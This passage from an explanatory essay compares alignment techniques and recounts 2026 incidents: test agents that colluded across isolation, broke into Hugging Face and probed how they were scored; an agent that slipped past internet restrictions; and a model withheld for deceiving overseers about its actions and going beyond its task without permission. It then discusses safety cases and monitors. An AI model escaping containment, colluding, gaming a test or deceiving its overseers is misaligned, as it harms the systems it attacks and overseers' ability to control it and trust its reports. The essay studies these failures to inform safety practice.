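A fifth technique, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, has the same answers as training on AI ratings. Developers can easily add any of these three kinds of training to their current methods, but using all three gives little extra protection because they share nearly all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because at least one should still work in every row but the last. However, Dung and Mai say that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

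Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about the question in the last row. Only one of the seven techniques avoids it. That technique, Scientist AI, would build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect such systems to be less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use them.

These judgements come from reasoning about the techniques, and few experiments support them. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

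### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

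Everybody survived, and OpenAI changed its practices. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also isolated untrusted code more strongly, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

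Christiano and Marks had this sort of learning in mind. A failure revealed weaknesses in the safeguards while people could still repair them, and the company accepted delays and costs to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running a model in a closed-off environment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

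The repairs left at least one gap. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). The company had tightened its network restrictions only weeks earlier. A sandbox is ordinary software, and like the software in earlier sections, this one had faults that its makers found only in use. Even a perfectly aligned model would not make the sandbox correct, and a misaligned one might search it for faults as an attacker would.

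The same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go beyond its task without permission. The tests worked, since the company found the problem before release. But alignment had become worse even though GPT-6.1 Astra was a close successor to a model OpenAI had released less than a month before. Good behaviour in one model therefore does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, even when the change between them is small.

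None of these incidents was a critical attempt, so they can't show what would happen at one. People can learn only from failures that someone survives, and a series of those would look much the same whether or not the next one was survivable. The incidents are better evidence about containment, because developers more than once believed wrongly that their agents were isolated.

### Safety cases before training

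The incidents also changed what counts as the first attempt. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies had designed their older safety policies around the release of a finished model. But the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI system can have real consequences before its release, so a safety check at release may come too late.

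On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and in 2024 *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

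Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises OpenAI's guidelines for AI training, which require a safety argument covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. A different member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders review the argument, and any of them can veto the training run. The run pauses automatically if an urgent alert goes unanswered for too long. There must also be a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

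These rules would have helped with some of the problems in earlier sections. A dissenting reader looks for mistakes, whereas many readers of Bentley's binary search assumed it was right. The pause rule allows for the safety case becoming false when the system changes, as the Shuttle's timing did. But the people who write the safety case, the dissent and the final review all work for the same company, so they may share a mistaken assumption.

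Outside assessors could reduce that problem. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The commentary welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

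Apollo's last claim matters most, because the evidence for the second and third depends on somebody noticing an attempt. If monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of known attempts is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI thereby concedes part of Yudkowsky's point, since a safety case for one model may not hold for the next.

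By 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set threshold of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. It would set them partly by how well a model predicts text, but results on that measure are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published.
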